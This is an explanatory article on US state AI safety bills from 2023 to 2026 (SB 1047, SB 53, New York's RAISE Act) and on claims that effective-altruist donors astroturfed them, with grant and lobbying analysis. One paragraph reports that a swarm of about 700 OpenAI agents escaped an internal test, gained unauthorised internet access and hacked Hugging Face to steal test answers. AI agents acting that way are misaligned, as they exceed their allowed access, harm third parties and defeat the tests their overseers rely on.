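# Astroturfing and "doomer cult" charges in AI legislative fights, 2023–2025

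## The bills, their sponsors and the accusation

Between 2023 and 2025, American lawmakers wrote their first bills on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, the danger that the most capable AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon, bring down a power grid or act outside their makers' control. Opponents objected to the bills' contents and also said that a small network of rich donors had paid for the think tanks, lobbyists and some of the congressional staff behind AI safety legislation, then passed off the result as public demand. Many of them called the people in this network "doomers", a mostly hostile name for those who think advanced AI may kill or disempower humanity, and some spoke of a doomer cult. The dispute was most intense over one California bill.

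### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered only frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by further training a covered model, if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that only built an app on another developer's model had no duties as a developer.

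Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that had released a model for anyone to download did not have to shut down copies held by others. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity.

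Companies would still have duties after releasing a model. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, a senior officer would sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company would report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. The bill also protected whistleblowers, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

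SB 1047 met little resistance at first. The Senate passed it on 21 May 2024 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*) by a vote of 32 to 1 (Goldman 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) then published a letter warning that the bill would stifle open-source AI and chill investment. The start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed it, as did much of Big Tech and researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. On the merits, opponents argued that the wording was vague, that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than models, and that developers would be liable for what customers did with their products. Wiener called it a "light touch, basic safety bill" and said the Attorney General could sue only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe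 followed. The final text also covered imminent threats.

The margins had narrowed by late August. The Assembly approved the amended bill 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing the bill and called the concerns behind it hypothetical.

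Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention who had sponsored or funded the bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had raised none of these objections while there was still time to amend it.

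### The laws that followed

When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he announced a group of experts to advise on AI rules, and their report became the basis of a second attempt. Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 on 7 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. In July he expanded it into a transparency measure based on the experts' advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the Assembly passed it by 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

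The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), called SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. The description is fair, since SB 53 drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. The largest developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who expose serious risks. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches of these duties, but the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, as Wiener's office stressed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

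An incident soon showed how much narrower SB 53 was than SB 1047. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from an internal test, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part, and that a state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires reports only for a short list of events outside evaluations, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time, but the bill's text partly supports him, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting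 on its own without a user's request. The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have argued at length over whether this one did.

SB 53 remains in force. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on kill switches, independent verification and wider incident reporting, two of which had been in the bill he vetoed (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

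New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat and former software engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. It passed in June 2025 by 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the Californian law and cut the maximum fines. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, who must register with the state and publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state exempts those reports from its public records law. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation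 and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Registration opened on 10 November 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since become the third state to enact such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 to 214, with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The Senate removed the clause by 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. The White House has since pursued the same goal through executive orders and litigation. There is still no comprehensive federal statute on AI.

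### Authors, sponsors and donors

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it. A sponsor is an outside organisation that openly asks for the bill and helps to write it, and its name appears in press releases and committee papers. Trade unions, police associations and business groups sponsor bills in Sacramento. Elsewhere in the United States, including New York, "sponsor" usually means the legislator. Readers from outside California can easily mistake the word for an admission that somebody paid.

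SB 1047 had three sponsors. One, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit directed by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Another, Encode, which was called Encode Justice until after the veto, began as a youth movement for AI regulation. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on incomes and corporate power and came to AI through that work. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The circle of people involved was small, with some overlap between groups. Nathan Calvin, who spoke for the CAIS Action Fund on the day of the veto, was general counsel of Encode by 2026.

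The donor at the centre of the accusation is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Goldman noted its support for CAIS and named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as a funder of other groups behind the bill.

These donors have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Part of the movement came to think that preventing human extinction does more good than almost anything else, and that advanced AI is one of the most likely causes of extinction.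 Many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work on the problem from inside. Because EA has people both in the leading laboratories and among those who want to regulate them, critics can accuse it of trying to stifle the industry and also of trying to monopolize it. The movement's reputation also suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried was then one of EA's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

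Under US tax law, a 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and need not name its donors publicly, but gifts to it are generally not deductible. Many causes have one of each, as CAIS does with its Action Fund. Most charities may also keep donors' names out of the public copy of their tax returns, so outsiders often have to trace the money through the grants that foundations disclose.

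### What counts as astroturfing

Astroturfing is the practice of presenting a campaign funded by a few people as a spontaneous grassroots movement. The term comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass.

- Is the paymaster hidden? The public, or the lawmakers at whom the campaign aims, cannot readily find out who is paying.
- Is the grassroots simulated? Letters, calls, petitions or local groups look like the work of ordinary citizens when a paid operation produced them.
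- Are there few real supporters? Take the money away and hardly anyone would hold the view, or care enough to act on it.

A campaign that meets all three criteria is astroturf. Lobbying by a funded group is different. Environmental organisations and chambers of commerce depend on other people's money, and a lobbyist who openly represents one deceives nobody about whose interest is at stake. Many people object to the influence that rich donors buy this way, but their objection is to the role of money in politics, and it applies to a16z as much as to Open Philanthropy.

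The campaign for SB 1047 is harder to classify. The bill's sponsors put their names and press contacts at the top of *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. They did not name their donors in the release, but Goldman's article in *Fortune* had reported in July 2024, more than two months before the veto, that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. The campaign's supporters are also hard to count. The release lists "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition, alongside trade unions and Hollywood actors, but a figure of that kind can only be a poll result, and answering a pollster is very different from joining a campaign.

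### Five claims in one

People who call the AI safety bills astroturf usually mean several things at once, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Money: donors close to effective altruism, above all Open Philanthropy, paid the organisations that promoted the bills. Grant records and tax returns can settle much of this.
2. Placed staff: the same donors paid for people to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, where they shaped AI policy from within.
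3. Drafting: outside groups wrote the bills, and the legislators lent their names.
4. Profit: the people behind the bills stood to gain from them. In the usual version this is regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve a company that the rules are meant to restrain, with Anthropic or OpenAI as the company. Another version concerns campaigners with a stake in businesses that would sell safety testing.
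5. Manufactured support: the polls, petitions and coalitions gave a false picture of what the public wanted.

One of these claims can be true while the rest are false. A donor can fund a group that has real popular support, and a legislator can openly take a bill's text from a sponsor. Astroturfing in the strict sense requires both manufactured support and a funder the public could not identify. The other claims may still matter to someone deciding how far to trust the bills' advocates, and the claim about profit would be serious even if all the funding had been public from the start.

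### Who made the accusation

The charge passed through several hands, and it changed on the way.

- March 2023: the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered an open letter for a six-month pause in AI training by tying it to longtermism, the view, common among effective altruists, that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Gebru had argued in *Wired* four months earlier that EA money was steering AI safety research.
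- June 2023: Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, wrote in an essay that AI risk had grown into a cult and that some of its experts were "paid to be doomers".
- October 2023: Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was financing the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies.
- July 2024: Goldman reported that Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had answered a list of EA-linked supporters of SB 1047 with the words "EA just doing EA things".
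- October 2025: David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for the wave of state bills.
- 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism by name, as Forlini reported, and in mid-September a Department of War account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

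The accusers had different aims. Gebru and her colleagues wanted regulators to deal with existing harms, such as biased systems and the exploitation of workers, and thought talk of extinction was drawing attention away from them. Andreessen, Tan and Sacks wanted fewer rules. The target also changed, from a philosophy to the donors who held it and then to a single company with a product to sell, so evidence for one version of the charge often does not support another. "We were called 'doomers' and 'decels'," Wiener told Mission Local. "Decel" is accelerationist slang for someone who wants to slow technology down. On the day of the veto, his ally Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, in turn blamed the defeat on the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

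## Donors and grants behind the sponsors

Donors seldom pay for a bill directly. Critics of SB 1047 describe a route that starts with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff pick the recipients and Good Ventures pays them. A charity such as the Center for AI Safety then spends the money on researchers, courses, prizes and, within legal limits, lobbying. Its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, can lobby without limit. It can sponsor a bill, send lobbyists to legislators' offices and register its support with the committees that hear it.

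Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, but CAIS does not have to show how it spent each one, and the Action Fund does not have to name its donors publicly. (OpenAI later tried to obtain donor records from several groups by subpoena.) Critics have therefore mostly relied on the better data about donors, adding up what effective altruist donors give to the whole field of AI safety. Those totals are very large, but it is harder to establish how much of the money had anything to do with a bill in Sacramento.

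### From half a billion to $1.5 billion

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, compiled the funding totals that most critics quote. She published the first in *2023*, Techdirt's review of that year's AI news. By her count, effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the "AI existential risk" field since 2014.

Outsiders can check her method, at least in outline, because she took the grants from these organisations' own websites and from two portals that collect such records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools gifts from many people. She left out grants for nearer-term problems such as privacy, fairness,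 disinformation and lost jobs.

Five months earlier, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) had given a similar figure, nearly half a billion dollars, for Open Philanthropy's spending alone. The two figures cannot both be exact, since Weiss-Blatt's covers several funders. They probably differ in which grants they count as AI safety.

Weiss-Blatt's later totals are much higher. In a post on X, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she mentioned a second summary of $883 million. She said neither sum included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. With FLI's money, she wrote, the totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

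Her arithmetic is roughly right: $500 million plus $665 million is $1.165 billion, and $883 million plus $665 million is $1.548 billion. But the increase from half a billion to a billion and a half is easy to misread as a surge in spending. UnHerd, for example, reported that her 2023 estimate had "since doubled". The highest total exceeds the lowest by about $1.05 billion, and $665 million of that, or 63 per cent, comes from adding FLI, which she had previously left out. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given FLI that money in 2021, two years before her first total appeared.

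In 2023 Weiss-Blatt attributed nearly 90 per cent of FLI's funds to Elon Musk. That cannot have been correct, because FLI had already received the $665 million gift from another donor.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In May 2025 David Sacks, by then President Trump's adviser on AI, discussed her map of the field with his co-hosts in the All-In podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. The moderator gave the total as $1.6 billion and compared the organisations to astroturf. Sacks read out her main points, which were that the groups had similar names, repeated the same arguments, shared staff and drew on the same source of money. He called the recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants "almost different fronts" for one ideology.

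In November Sacks went further, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in a post on X that cited Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for *Fortune* on the post, the figure of more than $1 billion, and the four donors to whom Weiss-Blatt traced much of the money: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Sacks called it "propaganda money" and used opinion polls to argue that it had worked.

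Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work aimed to speed up science and technology, and that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks. "We support thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks," a spokesperson said. In the reply she quoted, the spokesperson did not dispute the amount.

The amount of money is the strongest part of the charge. A few very rich people paid for most of this field, and Weiss-Blatt has good grounds for calling it top-down. But her list of four donors should include dates, because Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, fifteen months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The fund could not have made grants for the campaign, although groups might still have been spending its earlier ones.

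Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, disputed the idea of a single coordinated operation, telling Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's own map has hundreds of entries, including university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and organisations can share a vocabulary and a funder without taking instructions. Adelstein also said that rich people taking a risk seriously is no reason to dismiss it. That is correct, but Sacks was making a claim about where public opinion came from, which can be tested without settling whether AI is dangerous.

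Critics can fairly point out that groups with a common donor have a reason to stay on good terms with that donor, and that a dozen such groups can look to a busy legislator like a dozen independent voices. To show that the groups are fronts, however, critics would need evidence that a funder decided what the groups would say about a bill or made a grant depend on it. A map of grants does not contain that evidence. Not every group on the alarmed side of the debate has a rich patron, either. In a December 2025 article collected in *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, Weiss-Blatt herself described Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, as volunteer-run and without this kind of funding.

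### What the totals count

Weiss-Blatt's totals measure spending on a cause over about a decade. Half a billion dollars from 2014 to 2023 averages about $50 million a year, spread across computer science, philosophy, student groups, think tanks and advocacy.

A good deal of Open Philanthropy's funding for AI risk goes to technical research, some of it at companies. In 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which later opposed SB 1047. The grant was listed under risks from advanced AI, the same heading Open Philanthropy later used for CAIS. Any total of its AI risk grants since 2014 should therefore include $30 million for one of the bill's opponents, more than twice what CAIS received.

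Other grants went to universities and students. Anchorage Daily News listed think tanks, YouTube channels, prize competitions, research funding and scholarships, and a fellowship that could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year plus expenses. Open Philanthropy awarded two organisers at Stanford more than $1.5 million to start a programme on existential risk. These grants were meant to train people to work on AI risk, and some of those people later went into policy, but this is far less direct than paying a lobbyist to work on a particular bill.

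The history of the spending also doesn't fit well with Sacks's description of a campaign aimed at the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that for a decade wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, which created a supply of staff for AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Videos for a mass audience were a change of strategy. ControlAI, one of the groups making that change, sponsored an episode of the popular science series *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, explained the new approach by saying there was a "massive awareness gap with the public", which would be surprising if a billion dollars of propaganda had already succeeded.

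Adding up grants also risks counting the same dollar twice, because large donors often give to organisations that then make grants of their own. Weiss-Blatt reported in April 2026, in another article in her Techdirt profile, that FLI had given $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk. A total that includes both this grant and the $665 million that Buterin gave FLI counts the $500,000 twice.

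Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both publish grant databases, and the same grant can appear in each, so it is easy to count twice. For example, an April 2023 grant of $4,025,729 to CAIS is listed on Open Philanthropy's site and in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023). Both records describe a single payment, which Open Philanthropy recommended and Good Ventures made.

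Weiss-Blatt did not explain in her 2023 article how she treated transfers between funders, so the size of any overlap is uncertain, though it may not be large. Her decision to add FLI's $665 million matters more, because the earlier totals counted grants that funders had made, while the $665 million is what FLI received, whether or not it had spent the money. A careful count would include either the gifts to grantmakers or the grants they made, but not both.

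### The $43 billion figure

The largest figure in the dispute comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The report describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic, including its founders, board members, investors and employees. By the group's count, the network has already deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion.

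Those two sums make $43.7 billion, but donors have yet to give nearly 87 per cent of it. Much of the expected money depends on Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The eventual gifts will depend on the share price, the founders' timing and their choice of causes, and may well change American philanthropy and politics. But money that donors had not yet given in 2026 cannot have funded support for a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 or one that he signed in 2025.

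Most of the money already spent also went to causes other than AI. The largest item Bull Moose Project names is $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. That is close to everything the organisation has ever given to all causes. In a review of its work in 2023, Open Philanthropy said its giving had risen above $750 million a year and listed support for clinical trials of a malaria vaccine among its achievements. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts AI safety at $336 million out of more than $4 billion since 2014. The page is machine-compiled, and the figure may be too low, given the newspaper estimate of nearly half a billion by mid-2023. By either figure, the great majority of the $3.9 billion went to malaria, farm animals, scientific research and the organisation's other causes.

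Bull Moose Project separately counts more than $611 million in political giving by the network, 99.8 per cent of it to Democrats, with $135 million from Moskovitz. The partisan lean is real and helps explain why Republicans distrust these donors, but it is weak evidence about AI bills because Democrats were divided over SB 1047. A Democratic governor vetoed the bill, and the three congressional critics listed in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, are also Democrats (Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna). The group stretches the network further by including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as donors, and by listing the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which handle money for a wide range of left-leaning causes, among its organisations.

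In the part of its report on state law, Bull Moose Project says the network has begun to copy SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. The report's summary gives no lobbying costs for any of these states. A figure for even one would have been better evidence of who pays for AI bills than the $43 billion is.

*Misanthropic Altruism*, from Pirate Wires, another critic, reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism deployed $1.25 billion in 2025. Much of that very probably went to health and other work unrelated to AI, since Open Philanthropy alone was giving more than $750 million a year across all its causes by 2023. Two weeks later, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) estimated pledged shares in OpenAI and Anthropic at well over $100 billion. Like the $37.8 billion, this is a forecast, so it is a reason to watch what these donors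 do next but a poor guide to what they funded between 2023 and 2025.

### Who funded the three sponsors

The charge about money is much more specific when it concerns the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Weiss-Blatt wrote in 2023 that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 per cent of its funds. Pirate Wires reported in July 2024 that CAIS had received "around $10m" from Open Philanthropy. The policy writer Dean Ball put the amount at "nearly $10m" in a passage that From the New World reprinted, but the grant records show a higher total than either figure.

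| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |
| Total | $12,485,288 | |

Without the last grant the sum is $10.6 million, so the critics may have missed that grant. They were still right about the main point, that Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the charity whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047. Anyone could look the grants up.

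Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) describes CAIS as doing "technical research and field-building". By April 2023 the funder was describing its work as research, field-building and advocacy. Open Philanthropy therefore knew that it was supporting an organisation that tried to influence people outside research, although none of the grant descriptions mentions a bill. The February grant is the easiest to discount as support for advocacy, since Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) links it to philosophers, a workshop on making AI systems harder to fool, and prizes at a machine-learning conference.

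Open Philanthropy said in *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) that the grant would cover approximately one year of operations. That year includes the whole legislative life of SB 1047, from its introduction in February 2024 to its veto in September, so the money probably helped keep CAIS running throughout the fight. But funders make exit grants to groups they have decided to stop supporting, and October 2023 would have been an odd time to make that decision if Open Philanthropy saw CAIS as its means of passing a law in California.

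The next link, from the charity to its lobbying arm, is less well documented. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Action Fund, said on a podcast in May 2024 that CAIS had set it up partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries and a 501(c)(3) could not do direct policy work. (Charities can do some.) Calvin later told Pirate Wires that CAIS created the Action Fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The site combined the two remarks into its own sequence, in which Wiener first contacted CAIS about AI regulation and asked for a co-sponsor only after the Action Fund existed. In both versions Wiener's interest came before the group, which helps explain why it exists but not who funded it. A 501(c)(4) can raise money from people who never gave to its sister charity.

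Even if none of the $12.5 million was given for lobbying, the grants could have supported it indirectly. Recipients may spend general support as they see fit, and a grant that covers rent and researchers' salaries frees the recipient's other income for different uses. The grants show that Open Philanthropy strengthened the organisation from which the Action Fund grew. The claim that Open Philanthropy bought the bill would need a further document to support it, such as a grant to the Action Fund or a budget for SB 1047.

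The other sponsors fit the accusation less well. Economic Security California Action also has a rich patron, but one with a different cause. It belongs to the Economic Security Project, which Chris Hughes, another co-founder of Facebook, helped start in 2016 to campaign for guaranteed incomes. Its sponsorship is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill came entirely from effective altruist money.

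Encode began in 2020 with a campaign against the use of algorithms in California's bail system, an issue closer to the concerns of Timnit Gebru and her colleagues than to extinction risk. Its origins do not show who funded it by 2024, and Goldman's report that Tallinn had supported other groups behind SB 1047 means there could be more links to the same donors. But Pirate Wires and From the New World gave evidence about the funding of only one of the three sponsors, and neither traced a grant to Encode or to Economic Security California Action.

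### From the headline to the lobbying budget

Tax law gives a rough estimate of how much of its money CAIS could have spent on lobbying. A charity can choose a spending test that lets it spend on lobbying each year up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of its charitable budget, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest. The total can't exceed $1 million a year.

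If CAIS had chosen this test, saved all four of Open Philanthropy's grants until 2024, spent every dollar that year and had no other income, its lobbying limit would have been roughly $774,000. That is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million, plus about $549,000, or 5 per cent of the remaining $10,985,288. The limit would have been about 6 per cent of the grants and 0.15 per cent of Weiss-Blatt's original half a billion. Any money CAIS gave the Action Fund to pay for lobbying would have counted towards the same limit.

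CAIS had surely spent some of the grants before 2024, which would lower its lobbying limit, while income from other donors would raise it, though never above $1 million. Charities that do not choose this test fall under a vaguer rule, that lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what they do. The calculation leaves out direct gifts to the Action Fund, which have no ceiling and may never be made public. It also uses the tax code's narrow definition of lobbying, which excludes a good deal of research and public argument that can help a bill advance. Still, CAIS could legally have paid for only hundreds of thousands of dollars of lobbying out of these grants. People who cite a billion dollars in an argument about SB 1047 are off by a factor of more than a thousand, unless they have evidence of direct gifts to the lobbying arm.

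California's lobbying reports are more direct evidence of lobbying on the bill than any map of grants, and they cover both sides. An organisation that employs lobbyists or hires a lobbying firm must report to the Secretary of State every quarter how much it paid and which bills it tried to influence. The rule applies equally to 501(c)(4) groups and technology companies, however many bills they lobby on. Weiss-Blatt did not list these reports among her sources in 2023.

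Lobbying reports have a serious weakness as a way to compare SB 1047's sponsors with its opponents, because filers do not have to divide their spending by bill. If a company spends $300,000 in a quarter and lists thirty bills, an equal split would assign $10,000 to each, although the company might have spent nearly all of it on one. A small sponsor that reports $60,000 for lobbying on two bills would then seem to have outspent the company three to one per bill. Assigning the company's entire $300,000 to a single bill would be just as misleading in the other direction. A fair comparison has to give a range for each filer, from a small share of its total up to all of it.

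The reports also omit the donors behind nonprofits that lobby. They don't show whether a filer supported or opposed a bill, so readers have to check the lists of supporters and opponents in the legislature's committee papers. Companies can lobby through trade associations, which report their own payments but not how much each member contributed to a particular fight. The reports mostly exclude essays, research papers and podcast interviews unless someone pays for them to urge the public to contact legislators. Super PACs report their spending in election filings instead. These gaps hide money on both sides, including part of what a venture capital firm or technology company can spend against a bill.

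## Grant-funded staff in Washington

Lobbying reports also leave out advisers who work in a lawmaker's office while an outside group pays their salary. The main source for the claim about placed staff is Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy paid more than a dozen advisers, some of them in think tanks. The article covered only the federal government and came out almost four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

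### The Horizon fellowship

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of a programme Open Philanthropy advertised in 2021. The programme offered people with a background in AI or biotechnology a full-time post in Washington, usually for a year, with the salary covered. Congressional fellows would get three weeks of training and then three weeks to find an office. The organisers coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but the offices did the hiring. Candidates who weren't hired had to leave the programme. Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" among the duties of a congressional fellow.

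In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows. By October 2023 fellows were working in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Politico asked the congressional offices what their fellows did.

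| Office | Fellow | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal | AI fellow who came straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on his plan to license AI developers; said he makes his own decisions |
| Sen. Martin Heinrich | AI fellow, present at a closed Senate forum on AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Sen. Mike Rounds | AI fellow, present at the same forum | None |
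| Sen. Todd Young | Biosecurity fellow | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| House Science Committee | AI fellow | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI fellow, whom the committee later hired | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

These answers are hard to check from outside, and Blumenthal's leaves open the most important question, whether a fellow in his office helped with the licensing proposal he and Senator Josh Hawley had just made. It is quite possible that one did.

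Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay for fellows both on Capitol Hill and in federal agencies. In a July 2024 letter posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz described it as a programme for agencies, which is closer to the statute. Congressional offices take outside fellows under their own chamber's ethics rules. Cruz added that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily count them. Sometimes the government bears the cost instead of the donor. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan while he advised the Biden White House on AI, and that the government reimbursed the university every month.

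Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary. That had not happened by October 2026, when Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, could find no House member who directly employed anyone to work only on AI, though one was about to.

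### Selection and placement

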